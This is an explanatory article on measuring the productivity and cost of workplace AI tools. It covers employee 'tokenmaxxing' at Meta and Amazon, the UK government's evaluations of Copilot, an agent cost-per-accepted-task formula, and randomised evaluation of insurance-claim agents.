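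Counting tokens helps to control costs, but an agent that fails five times uses more tokens than one that succeeds on the first try. Token counts also become much less informative when staff think a high count will help them. Fortune (2026) cited Goodhart's law, which holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In the spring of 2026, employees at several technology companies were using AI to raise their usage figures, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by the tokens they consumed. Together they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The Decoder reported that some left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard closed two days after news of it broke, according to Fortune (2026). Meta had not asked for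 the leaderboard, so even an unofficial ranking can distort behaviour.

Amazon employees used an in-house agent tool called MeshClaw to raise their token counts by automating unnecessary work, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching it anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, eventually asked employees not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely described developers at Microsoft and Salesforce using extra tokens for the same reason.

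Some executives still treat token spending as a sign of productivity. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 of tokens. Nvidia profits when firms use more tokens. For the employer to break even, $250,000 of tokens a year would have to make the engineer's work worth $250,000 more a year.

Lines of code fail as a measure for a similar reason. AI can write almost unlimited code, and in the GitHub data, lines of code rose 17-fold while releases rose by 30%.

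Self-reported time savings are at least an attempt to measure the benefit, but people judge their own speed badly, as the METR trial found. A survey can make this worse by asking how much time AI saved without letting people answer that a task took longer, because it then records no slowdowns.

Usage logs can help test reports of time saved. A manager can divide the hours people say they save by the number of times they used the tool, then compare the saving per use with how long the task takes.

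### What UK government departments found

The UK government has published several evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot that are detailed enough to show how the choice of method changes the result. The largest trial, reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but the trial had no comparison group.

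The Department for Business and Trade took part in that trial, and its records suggest that 26 minutes a day is too high, at least for its staff. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), gives figures from Microsoft's dashboard for October to December 2024. In an average week, 64% of the department's licence holders used Copilot at least once, but on an average working day only 30% did. Licence holders averaged 1.14 actions per working day, so each action would have had to save about 23 minutes to reach 26 minutes a day. That is plausible for summarising a long report but not for most emails.

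The department asked its 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The analysts then corrected these figures by counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the person had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

| Task | Hours saved, as reported | After unused outputs | After extra tasks too |
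|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Research summaries | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first correction is clearly right. The second may go too far, because a task someone could not have managed before may still be worth doing. If the diaries were accurate, the true saving for data analysis is probably between 0.6 and 1.7 hours.

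The analysts also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 minutes for the others, and scored higher for accuracy. In Excel, the Copilot users were slower, taking about 25 minutes compared with 21 for the others, and scored lower. The Excel result contradicts the saving on data analysis recorded in the diaries, but 11 people are far too few to settle which is right.

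The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Measuring productivity was not a main aim, and the department collected little data on it, so the finding doesn't show that productivity stayed the same.

The department also came close to running a proper experiment, because it gave about 30% of the licences to randomly chosen staff. It could have compared their work with that of similar colleagues who were not chosen, but it relied on diaries instead. About 35% of the volunteers returned usable diaries, compared with only 18% of the randomly chosen staff. The estimate of time savings leaves out anyone who ignored both Copilot and the diary.

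The Department for Work and Pensions compared Copilot users with non-users in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). In early 2025, its analysts asked 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails. This is better than asking users to guess how long the work would have taken without Copilot.

The headline saving was 19 minutes a day, but it depends on a questionable adjustment. Users spent 10 minutes less than non-users before adjustment, and 11 minutes less after the analysts allowed for grade, age, type of job and similar differences. The estimate rose to 19 only when they also allowed for interest in AI, arguing that enthusiasts may spend longer on such tasks anyway. But they measured that interest after people had used Copilot, and they acknowledge that using it may have changed how interested people were.

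The 19 minutes appears to be an average saving per task rather than a total for the day. The savings on the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information, and they average 19 minutes. Together they add up to 155 minutes, which is hard to believe as a daily total when only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour. The evaluation doesn't support multiplying 19 minutes by five to get a weekly saving of about 1.6 hours, even though the result is close to the figure in the invented example.

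The trial also had no baseline, and licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues rather than being assigned at random. Of the users who answered a question about the time they saved, 89% said they used it for other work, but this doesn't show how much time they reused or what that work was worth.

A broader survey found more modest savings. In the autumn of 2025, 27% of civil servants said AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. Many of the others may not have had a paid tool, so this doesn't contradict the trials, but multiplying a trial's average by the whole workforce could overstate the savings.

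### Agents and the cost of an accepted task

An agent that works through insurance claims has no seat, and its bill rises with every attempt. THE Journal argues that buyers should compare the cost of completing acceptable work, including the review it needs:

cost per accepted task = (tokens per attempt + checking per attempt) ÷ share of attempts accepted

Suppose an insurer can choose between two models. A person takes 20 minutes to handle a claim, which costs $20, and four minutes to check an agent's attempt, which costs $4.

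| | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | $0.30 | $1.50 |
| Checking per attempt | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Attempts accepted | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per accepted claim | $8.60 | $6.88 |
| Cost of 1,000 claims if people redo the failures | $14,300 | $9,500 |

The model whose tokens cost five times as much is cheaper per accepted claim, because people's time costs more than the tokens. Both models cost less than the $20,000 it would take to handle all 1,000 claims by hand. The model with the pricier tokens would stay worthwhile until its acceptance rate fell to about 28% ($5.50 ÷ $20).

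The firm needs the average cost over many tasks, since a few runs can cost far more than the typical one. It also has to allow for mistakes that get past the checker. If one accepted claim in 100 contains an error that costs $300, that adds $3 per claim, twice the price of the tokens. (The firm should subtract the errors that people would have made on the same claims.)

The acceptance rate can become a target as easily as token counts did. A reviewer under pressure to show progress will accept weaker work, so a second person should recheck a random sample of the work without knowing whether an agent or a colleague did it. A manager can also raise the rate by sending the agent only easy claims.

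Assigning claims at random to AI agents and people solves that problem. It also solves much of the sample-size problem, because a department has far more claims than staff. If the standard deviation of the cost of handling a claim is 80% of the mean, detecting a 10% difference takes about 1,000 claims per group, which a busy department might process in a week. Because the trial randomizes claims rather than staff, nobody has to give up AI for months.

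Some vendors charge by result, so they bear the cost of failed attempts. In the survey by Fu and colleagues, 33% of buyers preferred this outcome-based pricing, but only 13% mainly encountered it, compared with 45% for usage-based pricing. Under outcome-based pricing, a buyer still has to pay for checking the results and agree with the vendor on what counts as a result. The vendor earns more if that definition is lenient.

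### Deciding before the results arrive

Before starting an AI project, a firm should write down what result would lead it to expand, change or cancel the project. Otherwise the evaluation may come too late to affect the decision. The National Audit Office advises audit committees to ask how their organisation will make that decision and measure success. Fu and colleagues found that user enthusiasm and an executive's support were most often the deciding factors when a firm expanded a pilot, and concluded that "the ROI case ratifies what people already believe".

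Firms that track returns and close weak projects report better results, with positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives, according to Gartner figures in CIO Dive. Part of the difference may arise because closing failed projects raises the success rate among those that remain. If five of ten projects fail and the firm closes four of the failures, five of the remaining six (83%) are successes, even if the firm chose its projects no better than anyone else. A firm therefore has to include the money spent on closed projects when it calculates its returns.

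Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* says the institute recommends reporting ranges instead of a single figure, building measurement into a project from the start, and tracking error rates and staff well-being as well as time. For the invented firm, assuming 0.75 to 1.5 hours saved and 30% to 50% of that time reused gives a net value between −$487,000 and +$382,000. A board that saw this range would probably ask for better evidence before renewing every licence.

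This calculation may not suit every project. The National Audit Office calls it "a major flaw" to judge experiments by the value-for-money tests used for established technology, because experiments take longer and fail more often but can bring far larger returns. The Magenta Book, the UK government's evaluation manual, now has an annex on testing and adapting a project before any full assessment of its impact, according to the Civil Service blog (2026).

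A firm can allow for this by giving experiments a fixed budget and an end date, and judging them by what it learns. The full calculation can wait until someone proposes to buy the tool for everyone. The invented firm could reasonably renew licences for teams with a large measured gain, withdraw licences that nobody uses, and run the staggered rollout for longer in the other teams.
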